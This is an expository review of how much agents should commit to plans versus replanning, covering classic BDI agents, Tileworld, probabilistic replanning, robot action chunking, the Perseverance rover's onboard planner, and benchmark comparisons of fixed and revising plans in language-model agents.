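In the same period, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known defence of commitment, based on the limits of the agent's reasoning. Real agents can't weigh every possible course of action at every moment, and the world keeps changing while they think. An ideal agent without these limits would gain nothing by ruling options out. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who built Bratman's ideas into software, explain in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* that an intention helps an agent because it determines which problem to work on next and excludes options that conflict with what the agent has already decided.

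Rao and Georgeff illustrate deliberation with a congressman, Phil, who can defend his House seat, run for the Senate or retire. He may first commission an opinion poll, which has two possible results. He has three strategies without a poll and 3² = 9 with one, because he can choose any of the three options for each result. That makes 12 strategies. Phil doesn't seriously consider retiring, and leaving it out reduces the total to 2 + 2² = 6. The saving grows quickly with a longer series of decisions.

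The saving has a drawback, since Phil may have been better off retiring. Rao and Georgeff therefore describe the problem as balancing commitment against reconsideration. Bratman's argument shows that some commitment is useful to a limited reasoner, but a designer can't use it to work out how much.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation to study that question and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid one square at a time, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes for points. The holes appear and disappear as it works. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best split of an agent's time between thinking and acting to depend largely on its environment, so they made both the agent and the environment adjustable.

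David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 on a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They varied two main quantities:

- **The rate of change** is how fast the world moves on relative to the agent. At a high rate, many holes come and go while the agent takes a few steps.
- **The planning cost** is the time the agent spends choosing a hole and a route, during which it stands still and the world does not.

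Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which carried out a whole plan before planning again, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. They measured effectiveness, which is the agent's score divided by the total score available during the run. Dividing by the available score makes runs comparable, because more holes appear in a fast world than in a slow one.

The bold agents were more effective when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed faster, the cautious agents did better because they could abandon a hole that had vanished and turn to one that had just appeared, while the bold agents kept heading for the vanished hole. Performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

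A simplified calculation shows why such a reversal happens. Suppose there is one hole at a time, which appears ten steps away and has a fixed chance of vanishing in the time the agent takes to walk one step. A new hole appears whenever the agent is ready to choose again. The bold agent plans once per hole and then walks all ten steps, even if the hole has vanished. The cautious agent plans before every step. The table gives the number of holes each would reach in the time it takes to walk 1,000 steps.

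| Chance that the hole vanishes, per step | Bold, cheap planning | Cautious, cheap planning | Bold, costly planning | Cautious, costly planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 91 | 91 | 50 |
| 1% | 89 | 86 | 81 | 45 |
| 5% | 59 | 66 | 52 | 27 |
| 10% | 34 | 45 | 29 | 13 |

When planning takes a tenth as long as a step, the cautious agent overtakes the bold one once the hole's chance of vanishing passes about 2% per step. When planning takes as long as a step, the cautious agent needs 20 units of time to reach a hole that the bold agent reaches in 11, so more holes vanish before it arrives, and it never catches up at any rate of change. The rate of change at which the cautious agent pulls ahead therefore depends on planning speed as well as the environment, and faster planning lowers it.

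A third kind of agent plans once and replans only when it notices that its hole has vanished, which we assume takes no time. When planning is slow and the hole has a 5% chance of vanishing, this agent reaches 66 holes, compared with 52 for the bold agent and 27 for the cautious one. Kinny and Georgeff also tested reactions of this kind and found that they made bold agents more effective. They help because noticing a relevant change can take much less time than reconsidering the whole plan.

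Commitment helps here for a different reason than in the earlier break-even calculation, where an agent did harm by abandoning good plans. Tileworld's cautious agent doesn't make that mistake and loses only time, which gives an agent little reason to be bold if its environment doesn't change while it deliberates.

Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later asked how an agent might choose when to reconsider, instead of following a policy its designer had fixed. Wooldridge and Simon Parsons had already defined the ideal agent as one that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. No agent can know this without deliberating, so Schut and Wooldridge had their agent estimate whether deliberating was worth more than acting at once. If there is a 5% chance that another hole is now a better target, and switching would save eight steps, reconsidering saves 0.4 steps on average,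 so the agent should reconsider only if that takes less time than 0.4 steps. Such an agent can be bold when little is changing and cautious when much is, but only if its estimates are reasonable and quick to compute.

### Planning as if nothing will go wrong

Researchers in the 2000s found that replanning could make up for surprisingly crude plans. In the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004, most entrants used methods that reason about probabilities. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it works. It first turns the problem into one in which every action has a certain result, then repeats three steps:

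```
problem = drop_probabilities(original)      # once, at the start
while goal not reached:
    plan = FF(problem, current_state)       # FF is a fast ordinary planner
    while current_state matches plan:
        execute next action
```

Planners can drop the probabilities in two ways. The version that won the competition kept only each action's most likely outcome. A later version splits an action into several, one for each outcome, and lets the planner choose among them. If picking up a block fails a quarter of the time, the planner has one action that lifts the block and another that drops it on the table, and can use whichever suits the plan. Both versions are far too optimistic about any single plan, but they work because the agent discards the plan as soon as something unexpected happens.

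The competition gave each planner up to 30 attempts at each of 20 problems, with 15 minutes for all the attempts at a problem. Yoon and colleagues later ran the second version on the same problems. Three of the 20 contain dead ends, which are states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Adding up the published results separately for these three gives:

| | Most likely outcome only | All outcomes as separate actions |
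|---|---|---|
| 17 other problems | 404 of 510 attempts succeeded | 509 of 510 |
| 3 problems with dead ends | 10 of 90 | 23 of 90 |

The first version failed all 30 attempts at a travel problem in which each journey ends with an action that very rarely works and must be repeated until it does. The planner kept only the most likely outcome, so it treated the action as one that never works and found no plan. The second version succeeded in all 30 attempts.

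Neither version of FF-Replan could deal with the dead ends. In one problem, the agent can drive to its destination by either of two routes. Only one route has spare tyres along the way, and a flat tyre without a spare ends the attempt. Each version reached the destination in 7 of 30 attempts, while another entrant reached it every time.

Yoon and colleagues also ran the second version on the problems from the 2006 competition. Averaged over nine kinds of problem, it succeeded in 77% of attempts, against 54% for that year's official winner. Its successful attempts were sometimes very roundabout, averaging 588 actions on a ball-catching problem. They attributed much of this success to competition problems that didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. Many cases of the 2006 tyre problem needed no careful choice of route, and FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky in the others.

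Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, give the conditions under which a planner can't rely on such luck. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises them. There must be more than one way to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which one it takes, and there must be a dead end that it can make less likely without giving up on the goal. If a robot can drop a block but always pick it up again, replanning only takes extra time. If no action can lower the risk of the dead end, planning with probabilities can't help either.

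In one small example, a person is stuck on a roof after a ladder has fallen. She can call for help, and someone will certainly put the ladder back, or she can climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The best plan is to call for help, which succeeds 100% of the time.

A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action treats climbing down as safe, because a safe descent has a 60% chance. Climbing down also takes fewer steps, so the planner chooses it and succeeds 60% of the time. A planner that treats each outcome as a separate action does no better if it looks for the shortest plan, because it picks "climb down safely". Neither planner can correct its mistake after a fall.

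Little and Thiebaux also consider a planner that assigns each outcome a cost of −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability, so less likely outcomes have higher costs. A safe climb then has a cost of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner correctly calls for help. But this planner also fails if help is still certain but comes in one of three equally likely forms: a ladder, a rope or a fire engine. Each form has a probability of 1/3 and a cost of 1.10, so the planner chooses the climb. It compares single chains of events and doesn't add up the probabilities of the different ways in which calling for help succeeds.

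In the original story, a replanning agent that chooses to climb does 40 percentage points worse than the fixed plan "call for help, then use the ladder." The agent can't revise its plan after a fatal fall, so it must account for that risk before its first action. For an office agent, a payment to the wrong account can likewise be a mistake that replanning can't undo.

Looking ahead even a little can help. Yoon and colleagues had an agent simulate each available action several times, let FF-Replan continue from the result, and choose the action with the best average outcome. This significantly improved performance on a 2006 problem in which putting down a block can detonate it and destroy whatever is beneath.

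### Repairing a plan or planning afresh

An agent that decides to revise its plan can either adapt the old one or plan again from its current situation. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that adapting the old plan offers no provable gain in efficiency in the worst case. It can even be harder than planning from scratch when the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible, because the planner has to find a plan that works and also establish that no other working plan keeps more of the old one.

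This result concerns the hardest problems, and later experiments were more favourable to repair. In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared repair with replanning, using a version of the LPG planner modified to start from the existing plan. Repair kept more of the original plan and could also produce the new one faster. Researchers who extended the method to hierarchical plans, in which broad tasks break down into smaller ones, confirmed both findings. Fox and her co-authors borrowed the word "stability" from control theory to describe the similarity between the new plan and the old, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025).

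Classical planning researchers measured stability by counting the actions that appear in either the original plan or the revised one, but not both. Suppose an agent is paying a caterer's invoice and has two steps left, paying by transfer and replying to her, when the bank rejects her account number. A repaired plan might keep both steps and add two before them, asking her for the correct number and reading her answer, so it differs from the original by two actions. A plan made from scratch might replace both steps with opening her website, paying by card and sending her the receipt. The invoice gets paid under both plans, but the second differs from the original by five actions, two dropped and three added.

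The count matters most when a person has approved the plan. A manager who has already checked the original needs to examine only two new steps in the repaired version, but almost all of the fresh plan. Planning researchers have given this as a separate reason for stability, arguing that people who have validated a plan find a similar one easier to follow and less work to validate. More recent planners treat similarity as the main objective and guarantee the closest workable plan, a guarantee the original repair methods lacked.

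However, a plan that stays close to the old one may take longer to carry out than a new one, so repair suits tasks where duration isn't the main concern. Measuring stability by counting changed actions also treats all changes alike. William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued that a replanner should instead protect the commitments that others rely on. If the agent has told the caterer to expect a transfer on Thursday, replacing the transfer affects her more than changing all of the agent's mailbox searches.

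## How long can a robot act without looking again?

A robot arm may make 50 small movements a second, so its designers must decide how many it should carry out before it looks again. The usual method is receding-horizon control, in which the robot plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few, observes the result and plans again:

```
while not done:
    observation = observe()
    plan = policy(observation)       # H movements
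    for action in plan[:s]:          # only the first s
        execute(action)
```

The prediction horizon *H* is the number of movements in each plan, and the execution horizon *s* is the number the robot carries out before it looks again. With *s* = 1, the robot is a reactive agent that plans ahead. If *s* covers the whole task, the robot follows a fixed plan. FF-Replan kept its plan until something unexpected happened, but this loop replans every *s* movements, whether or not anything has changed.

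Receding-horizon control, in which a robot plans more steps than it carries out before replanning, helps with tasks where a good first move looks bad in isolation, such as pulling back to get round an obstacle. *Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy* (2024) removed it from a learned robot controller. Performance fell by about 15% on tasks of more than 100 steps and rose slightly on the one short task, which had 30 steps.

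A larger *s* saves computation because the robot calls its model less often. It also tends to make movement smoother, since the arm can jerk when it switches from one plan to the next. But the robot acts on older information. At 20 movements a second, 15 movements take 0.75 seconds, and in that time a cube on a conveyor belt moving at 5 cm per second travels 3.75 cm. With *s* = 5, it travels only 1.25 cm before the robot looks again.

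### Why committing can help

An action chunk is a short sequence of movements that a robot carries out without choosing again partway through. Chunks became standard around 2023 in robots that learn by imitation. To train such a robot, a person operates it by remote control, and a neural network learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images. The trained network is the robot's policy.

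*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced Action Chunking with Transformers, or ACT. Its real-world tasks took a person 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 movements. A policy that predicts 50 movements at a time makes only 8 to 14 predictions in such a task, so it has fewer chances to make an error. Errors in imitation also compound, because a small one can put the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

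ACT inserted a battery into a remote control in 24 of 25 attempts, while four earlier methods failed every time. Those methods differed from ACT in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting actions in chunks. ACT also computed a new chunk at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions, so it didn't commit to carrying out each chunk as first predicted.

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) varied how many movements a robot carried out before looking again. Its policy generally did best with about eight. It did much worse when the robot looked again before every movement, and very long sequences also lowered success because the robot reacted too late.

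Choosing one step at a time did badly partly because people solve the same task in different ways. In one of the paper's tasks, the robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it to the left or the right. A policy that chooses again at every step may keep switching between the two routes. A chunk keeps the robot on one route long enough to pass the point where it could go either way.

Pauses cause a similar problem. Suppose people always wait nine steps after gripping a handle and then pull. The camera image hardly changes during the wait, so a policy that sees only the latest image learns to wait with 90% probability at each step. It pulls too early 61% of the time, and 4% of the time it is still waiting after 30 steps. A chunk that begins when the pause does can contain all nine waits and the pull.

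Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation on four simulated tasks. When policies learned from people, success was highest at intermediate execution horizons. The researchers then replaced the people with scripted demonstrators that acted only on what the policy could see, and success was highest at or near *s* = 1 on every task. When they added pauses and hidden intentions to the script on a furniture-assembly task, the advantage of longer runs returned. *Responsive Noise-Relaying Diffusion Policy* (2025) reports a similar result on a block-stacking task, using 500 demonstrations from a software agent that followed a single strategy. Executing one movement at a time did slightly better than executing eight at a time.

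If chunks compensate for a policy's limited memory, a policy with more memory should need them less. Zeng and colleagues gave policies either the last two or the last eight images and tested them on two real tasks. In one, the robot shakes a single pill out of a bottle. In the other, it slides a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip.

| Task | Images the policy sees | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 | *s* = 8 |
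|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With two images, the robot did best when it committed for longest, but with eight it did best when it looked most often. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the difference between the best results on the pill task, 90% and 75%, could be chance. In the simulated furniture task with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the advantage of long memory and frequent looking was only 2.6 percentage points (93.2% against 90.6%).

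More memory also requires more data. When the number of images increased to 12, the best result on both real tasks fell to 75%.

### Acting on old images without committing

A robot partway through a chunk is committed to its planned movements and is also acting on an old image. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, separated the two by building delayed policies, which choose a new movement at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. Another version used a random delay each time. The table shows success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires high precision.

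| | Latest image, new choice each step | Chunks | Old image, new choice each step | Random delay, new choice each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

On Libero-90, then, the robot gained from acting on old images, not from committing to a plan. An older image contains less relevant information, but the robot's mistakes have had less time to build up in it, so it looks more like the demonstrations. People's movements also lag behind what they see, and on these tasks the image from ten steps earlier best predicted their next movement.

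Lazzati and colleagues support the first of these reasons with a worst-case result for smooth systems without randomness. If a policy acts on the latest state, a small imitation error can grow in proportion to 2^*T* over *T* steps. With chunks or delays of *k* steps, the growth is at most proportional to (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*), provided the policy predicts well *k* steps ahead. For *T* = 20 and *k* = 10, 2^*T* is over a million, while (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*) is 121.

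On Tool Hang, a single delay recovered only about half of the gain from chunks, while random delays recovered nearly all of it. The researchers' explanation is that a chunked policy learns to predict each movement from images of many ages, and that using these predictions in turn evens out their errors, much as a group of separately trained models would.

The two research groups disagree about how much people's pauses and hidden intentions matter. On Libero-90, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much the demonstrators relied on the past and how much chunks helped. The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement, since Libero supplies 50 demonstrations per task and Zeng and colleagues mostly used at least 200. When Zeng's group cut its furniture task to 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated the simple script did best with *s* = 4, which suggests that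 compounding errors matter more when data is scarce.

Both groups' results imply that commitment helps largely because the policy is weak. A robot with little data or memory can gain by looking less often, just as an agent with poor judgement can gain by reconsidering its plan less often. As the policy improves, commitment helps less, but it still makes the robot react late.

### When something unexpected moves

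In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) measured how the balance shifts as conditions become less predictable. A policy pushed the T-shaped block in simulation while the researchers added random disturbances to its movements.

| Strength of disturbance | Carries out whole chunks | Chooses again at every step | Chooses again at every step, with Bidirectional Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
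| None | 64% | 49% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 38% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 30% | 32% |

Commitment improved success by 15 percentage points without disturbances but reduced it by 17 with the strongest disturbances. Commitment can therefore help or hurt the same policy on the same task, depending on how much happens that the policy didn't predict.

The researchers designed Bidirectional Decoding to get both benefits. At every step, the robot generates several candidate chunks and favours those close to the one it was already following, so it doesn't switch strategy without reason. It also favours candidates that resemble the output of a well-trained version of the policy and differ from that of a poorly trained one. The method did best in both disturbed conditions but didn't match executing whole chunks in the undisturbed one. It also raised the computing time from 13 to about 26 milliseconds. In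 a real-world test, a robot trying to pick up a cup that someone was pulling along by a string succeeded twice as often with Bidirectional Decoding as with any alternative.

### Time lost to computing

The simulators in these comparisons generally stand still while the policy computes, so the losses they show come from old information and not from slow computers. A real robot has both problems. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, define the computing delay in steps as

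```
d = ⌊ time to compute a chunk / time per movement ⌋
```

Many robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are slow compared with the arm they control. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) measured about 170 milliseconds for one pass through its model, a delay of about six control steps.

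The simplest way for a robot to handle the delay between chunks of movements is to stop and wait. Black and colleagues used a model called π0.5, which took 76 milliseconds to compute a chunk, plus another 10 to 20 to send data over the network. A robot that carries out 25 movements in half a second and then waits for the next chunk is idle about 15% of the time. If the delay is 200 milliseconds longer, as it might be with a bigger model or a distant server, the robot is idle about 37% of the time.

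A robot can instead compute the next chunk while it is still moving, but the new chunk may not follow smoothly from the old one. If the arm has started moving over an obstacle and the new chunk goes under it, switching produces a violent jerk, and averaging the two may steer the arm into the obstacle.

The robot will carry out the next *d* movements before the new chunk is ready. Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, fixes those movements and generates the rest to follow on from them, with more freedom to change the later ones. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) trains the policy to do this, which leaves less to compute while the robot is moving.

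The researchers tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, for a total of 28 hours of robot time. When they added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, the robot didn't slow down with real-time chunking, but it became steadily slower when it stopped to wait. Averaging overlapping chunks under these delays shook the arms badly enough to trigger a safety stop. In simulation, real-time chunking did better the more often the robot looked, so smoother joins between chunks removed one of the main reasons for acting for long without looking.

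Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, show the effects of delay and old information on a task in which a robot picks a red cube from a conveyor belt. With *s* = 10, policies that stopped to compute succeeded in 20% of attempts, while methods that computed during movement succeeded in 60–75%. The methods also differed in other ways, but waiting explains much of the gap because the cube keeps moving while the robot stands still.

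With waiting removed, the best execution horizon depended on how long the policy had trained. After 1,000 training steps, the policy did best with *s* = 5, at 71%, and after 5,000 steps it did best with *s* = 15, at 67%. The 5,000-step policy barely moved at the start of each chunk, so when it looked again too soon, it saw almost the same scene, predicted the same slow start and made little progress. Its successful attempts took 15.1 seconds and 61 model calls with *s* = 5, but 8.6 seconds and 12 calls with *s* = 15.

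Old information still mattered on the faster belt, because a faster computer removes waiting but can't update a chunk that the robot has already committed to. When the robot made 30 movements a second instead of 20, it finished each chunk sooner and the cube had less time to move away. The best method then succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts (93%), up from 2 (13%).

### Letting the robot decide when to look

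No single execution horizon suits a whole task. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) estimates a new horizon for each chunk from the model's internal attention weights. The estimates are longer when the arm is moving through empty space and shorter when it is gripping or placing something. *PACE* (2026) ends each run where the predicted movement slows down, since slow points often mark the change from one part of a task to the next. It also found that the best fixed horizon for one task didn't carry over to others. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) adds a small network that learns the horizon by trial and error.

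Li and colleagues tested another approach, in which the robot generates 20 candidate chunks and looks again sooner when they differ more. On the conveyor task it never beat the best fixed horizon. Generating the extra candidates doubled the time before the first new movement, from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds. The differences between candidates were also a poor guide to when a new image would help. Candidates may differ because several movements are equally good, in which case another look changes nothing, and they may be similar even when the cube is about to move away.

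*Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) compares the predicted consequences of candidate chunks instead of the movements, so two different routes to the same cup count as agreement. This is closer to the test Schut and Wooldridge proposed for simulated agents, which was whether reconsidering was likely to be worth the time. But a prediction made before the robot acts can't include a disturbance that the model has no basis for predicting.

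### Plans for a whole task

The same choice arises when a language model plans a household chore as a sequence of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". In SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, the model scored how useful each available skill would be as the next step. A second component used the robot's current view to estimate how likely each one was to succeed, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest combined score.

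SayCan chose one step at a time, so it had no fixed plan. However, its language model got no feedback on whether the last skill had worked. If the robot dropped the sponge, the model's record still listed "pick up the sponge" as done, and the model would usually go on to the next step.

Inner Monologue, also from 2022, updated the model's prompt after each skill with information such as whether the skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. The model could then repeat a failed step or choose a different object. In kitchen tests, robots with this feedback completed more tasks than SayCan did, including when people deliberately interfered. Choosing each step separately therefore makes an agent adaptive only if the model choosing the steps also receives their results.

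### A day's plan on Mars

On 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove for two and a half hours along the rim of Jezero Crater on a route planned by Anthropic's Claude, an AI model. According to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used the same images and data that human planners use. It chose the waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions.

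Operators on Earth can't steer the rover as it drives. Mars is on average 225 million km away, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. Even if an operator responded to a problem as soon as they saw it, the command would reach the rover about 25 minutes after the problem occurred. Operators therefore usually send a plan for a day or more.

Planners have to write the rover's plan without knowing how long each activity will take or how cold the rover will be. Temperature matters because the rover uses energy to warm many of its parts before using them. If an activity overruns its slot, it can delay the next one or drain the battery, and nobody can step in. According to JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, planners typically overestimate time and energy and then add a margin, so the rover finishes early and sits idle with energy it could have used (JPL, 2024). In one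 JPL example, the battery's actual charge differed from the planned figure by 10%.

Suppose a rover has six hours, and each activity takes either 40 or 60 minutes with equal probability. A fixed timetable must allow 60 minutes for each activity, so it fits six and leaves the rover idle for an hour on average. If the rover instead starts each activity as soon as the last one ends, about 66% of the time it will have at least an hour left after the sixth, which is enough for a seventh even if that one takes the full 60 minutes.

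Perseverance can now make this kind of adjustment itself. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, report that its onboard planner entered primary operations on 5 October 2023. Operators supply the activities and a range of possible durations for each. The rover tracks its energy, heating and stored data, and decides when to wake, sleep and begin each activity. Waldram (2025), in *Rollout of the Simple Planner*, explains that it can adjust its schedule if an activity fails or ends earlier or later than expected. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) described higher productivity as an expected benefit, because scientists could set less cautious durations.

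The onboard planner recovers time and energy that the old margins wasted, but it makes review harder. Operators used to check one timetable, but now they must be confident in every timetable the rover might produce from their plan. They use software on the ground to predict how the onboard planner will behave. JPL (2025) dates the start of development to 2016 and the start of the formal test campaign to October 2021, so NASA spent about seven years, including two of testing, before it let the rover reschedule its own activities.

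## How much do language model agents lose when the step list is fixed?

The early experiments on this question, which date back to the first language model agents, were mostly meant to show that a new design worked. Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct in 2022 and compared it with models that acted without writing thoughts and models that reasoned without acting. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the best ReAct run completed 71%, while the best run without thoughts completed 45%. The result showed that thinking between actions helps, but it didn't measure the effect of fixing a plan, because they didn't test an agent that wrote its whole plan first.

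ReWOO, which Xu, Peng and colleagues introduced in 2023, came closer to testing that. Its planner writes every tool call before any of them runs and leaves labelled blanks for the results. If a user asks where the director of *Casablanca* was born, the plan might be:

```
E1 = search("director of Casablanca")
E2 = search("birthplace of " + E1)
```

Questions in the HotpotQA dataset require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The second search depends on the first result, but the planner can include it from the start. On these questions, ReWOO was slightly more accurate than ReAct and used about a fifth as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports equal accuracy on question answering with a half to a third as many tokens, though its planner could replan on demand.

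ADaPT, by Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), supported the opposite conclusion. Its executor first attempts the whole task. If the executor fails, a planner splits the task into smaller ones, and can split those again. ADaPT was tested on household tasks (ALFWorld), a shopping site and a crafting game. Its success rate was higher than that of ReAct, an agent that planned once and then executed, and other methods, by up to 27–33 percentage points depending on the benchmark. The two results are compatible, because an agent can usually tell from a question which facts to look up, but it can't tell from a household task which cupboard holds the mug.

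*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared all three arrangements on 165 tasks from WebArena. The researchers trained a planner to write broad steps, such as "find the project's top contributor and follow them", and an executor to turn the steps into clicks and typing. The table shows success rates for executors with different amounts of training.

| Executor | No plan (ReAct) | Plan written once | Plan rewritten after every action |
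|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.9% | 29.6% | 44.2% |
| Trained on the benchmark's examples | 36.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Also trained on generated examples | 37.0% | 43.6% | 53.9% |

Rewriting the plan raised success rates by 6 to 15 percentage points and allowed the best executor to solve 17 more of the 165 tasks. Executors with fixed plans did well at concrete jobs such as sorting a table or posting a comment, but struggled when they had to interpret content the planner hadn't seen. A rewritten plan can also store what the agent has learned. For instance, once the agent finds the top contributor, the planner can put that person's name into the remaining steps.

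Even the fixed plan beat ReAct in this experiment, but the planner had learned from about 15,000 extra generated plans that the ReAct agent never used. When an untrained planner wrote the plans, the best executor's success rate was 23.6%, compared with 37.0% without a plan. The planner that rewrote its plans also had extra training data for rewriting, so the best executor's 10-point gain doesn't measure the effect of commitment alone.

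### A fixed pipeline for repairing software

The fixed pipeline described in *Agentless* (2024) outperformed every open-source agent of the time at repairing software. It takes every bug through the same three phases: finding the faulty code, writing a repair, and validating it. The language model carries out each phase but never decides what to do next. The system fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, at an average cost of $0.70 each. OpenAI used it to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

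People wrote this plan, and it suits bug repair because nearly every bug needs the same broad steps. Bugs differ in which file is faulty and what the repair should be, and the model can fill in both along the way. But if validation shows that the wrong file was chosen, the model can't decide to go back and search again.

This advantage didn't last. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it reported that the model solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified through Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's own tools, which let the model edit files and debug repeatedly. Some of that 22-point gap may come from better tools, but the result suggests that the fixed phases held models back more as they became better at using what they observed.

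### Four planning modes on the same tasks

In September 2026, Oota and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They had three models attempt every task in each of four planning modes, whether or not the mode suited the task. In the fixed mode, a planner writes a list of steps and an executor works through them in order. In the revising mode, the planner may change the remaining steps after each step. A third mode splits the task into subtasks at several levels, and a fourth tries several complete plans and keeps the best result.

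The four benchmarks were ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 204 WebArena tasks, and Mind2Web, which has 1,341 tasks based on recordings of people using real websites. The table gives the average success rates over three runs, along with those of a plain ReAct agent with no written plan.

| Benchmark | Model | Fixed | Revising | Fixed minus revising | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 55.6% | 63.3% | −7.7 | 44.0% |
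| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 55.0% | 66.2% | −11.2 | 53.5% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 51.5% | 55.0% | −3.5 | 11.2% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 4.8% | 5.3% | −0.5 | 5.8% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 3.6% | 3.2% | +0.4 | 4.2% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 14.7% | 11.4% | +3.3 | 5.1% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2% | 39.5% | −2.3 | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 30.3% | 23.9% | +6.4 | 17.9% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 24.7% | 17.0% | +7.7 | 12.7% |
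| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2% | 38.9% | −1.7 | 45.5% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 36.4% | 31.5% | +4.9 | 33.2% |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 29.0% | 36.4% | −7.4 | 31.8% |

The fixed mode did worse in 7 of the 12 pairs and better in 5. Its average disadvantage was only 1 percentage point, but results varied widely between benchmarks. On ALFWorld, all three models did worse with a fixed plan, by an average of 7.5 points. On SWE-bench, the fixed mode was ahead by an average of 4 points. Three of the seven losses, all with DeepSeek, were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

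The theory of fixed plans would predict the ALFWorld result. The agent doesn't know where objects are until it looks, so a planner that writes "take the mug from the countertop" is guessing. On SWE-bench, the planner usually learns more from the problem report, and the code doesn't change while the agent reads it.

The fixed mode also beat plain ReAct in 7 of the 12 pairs, and the revising mode beat it in 8. Both modes divide a task into steps and give the executor one at a time. This division may explain their advantage over ReAct, particularly for a model like Gemma, which completed only 11% of the household tasks without it. Comparing the fixed mode with the revising mode therefore isolates the effect of commitment better than comparing it with ReAct.

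Other features of an agent's design mattered more than whether it committed to a plan. The mode with several levels of subtasks did better than both the fixed and revising modes in 9 of the 12 pairs. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, it completed 84% of tasks, about 21 percentage points more than the revising mode. It generally used more tokens, though, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

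### How much freedom the fixed plan left

The fixed mode was also much looser than its name suggests. Oota and colleagues told the planner that its plan was final, but on ALFWorld and SWE-bench they told the executor to treat each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and to ignore any step that didn't fit what the task needed. The software fixed the order in which the executor received the steps, but not how it responded to them.

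Suppose the plan is to take a mug from the countertop and put it in the coffee machine, but the mug is in a cupboard. An executor that must follow the plan fails at the first step. The executor in this experiment could search the cupboards, find the mug and carry on. The fixed mode still did worse on ALFWorld, even though its executor could recover from the kind of mistake that makes fixed plans fail.

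The executor in the revising mode had no such permission on these two benchmarks. It received one step at a time, and a separate call to the planner determined whether the rest of the plan should change. So in some cases the executor with the "fixed" plan had more freedom within a step than the one whose plan could change.

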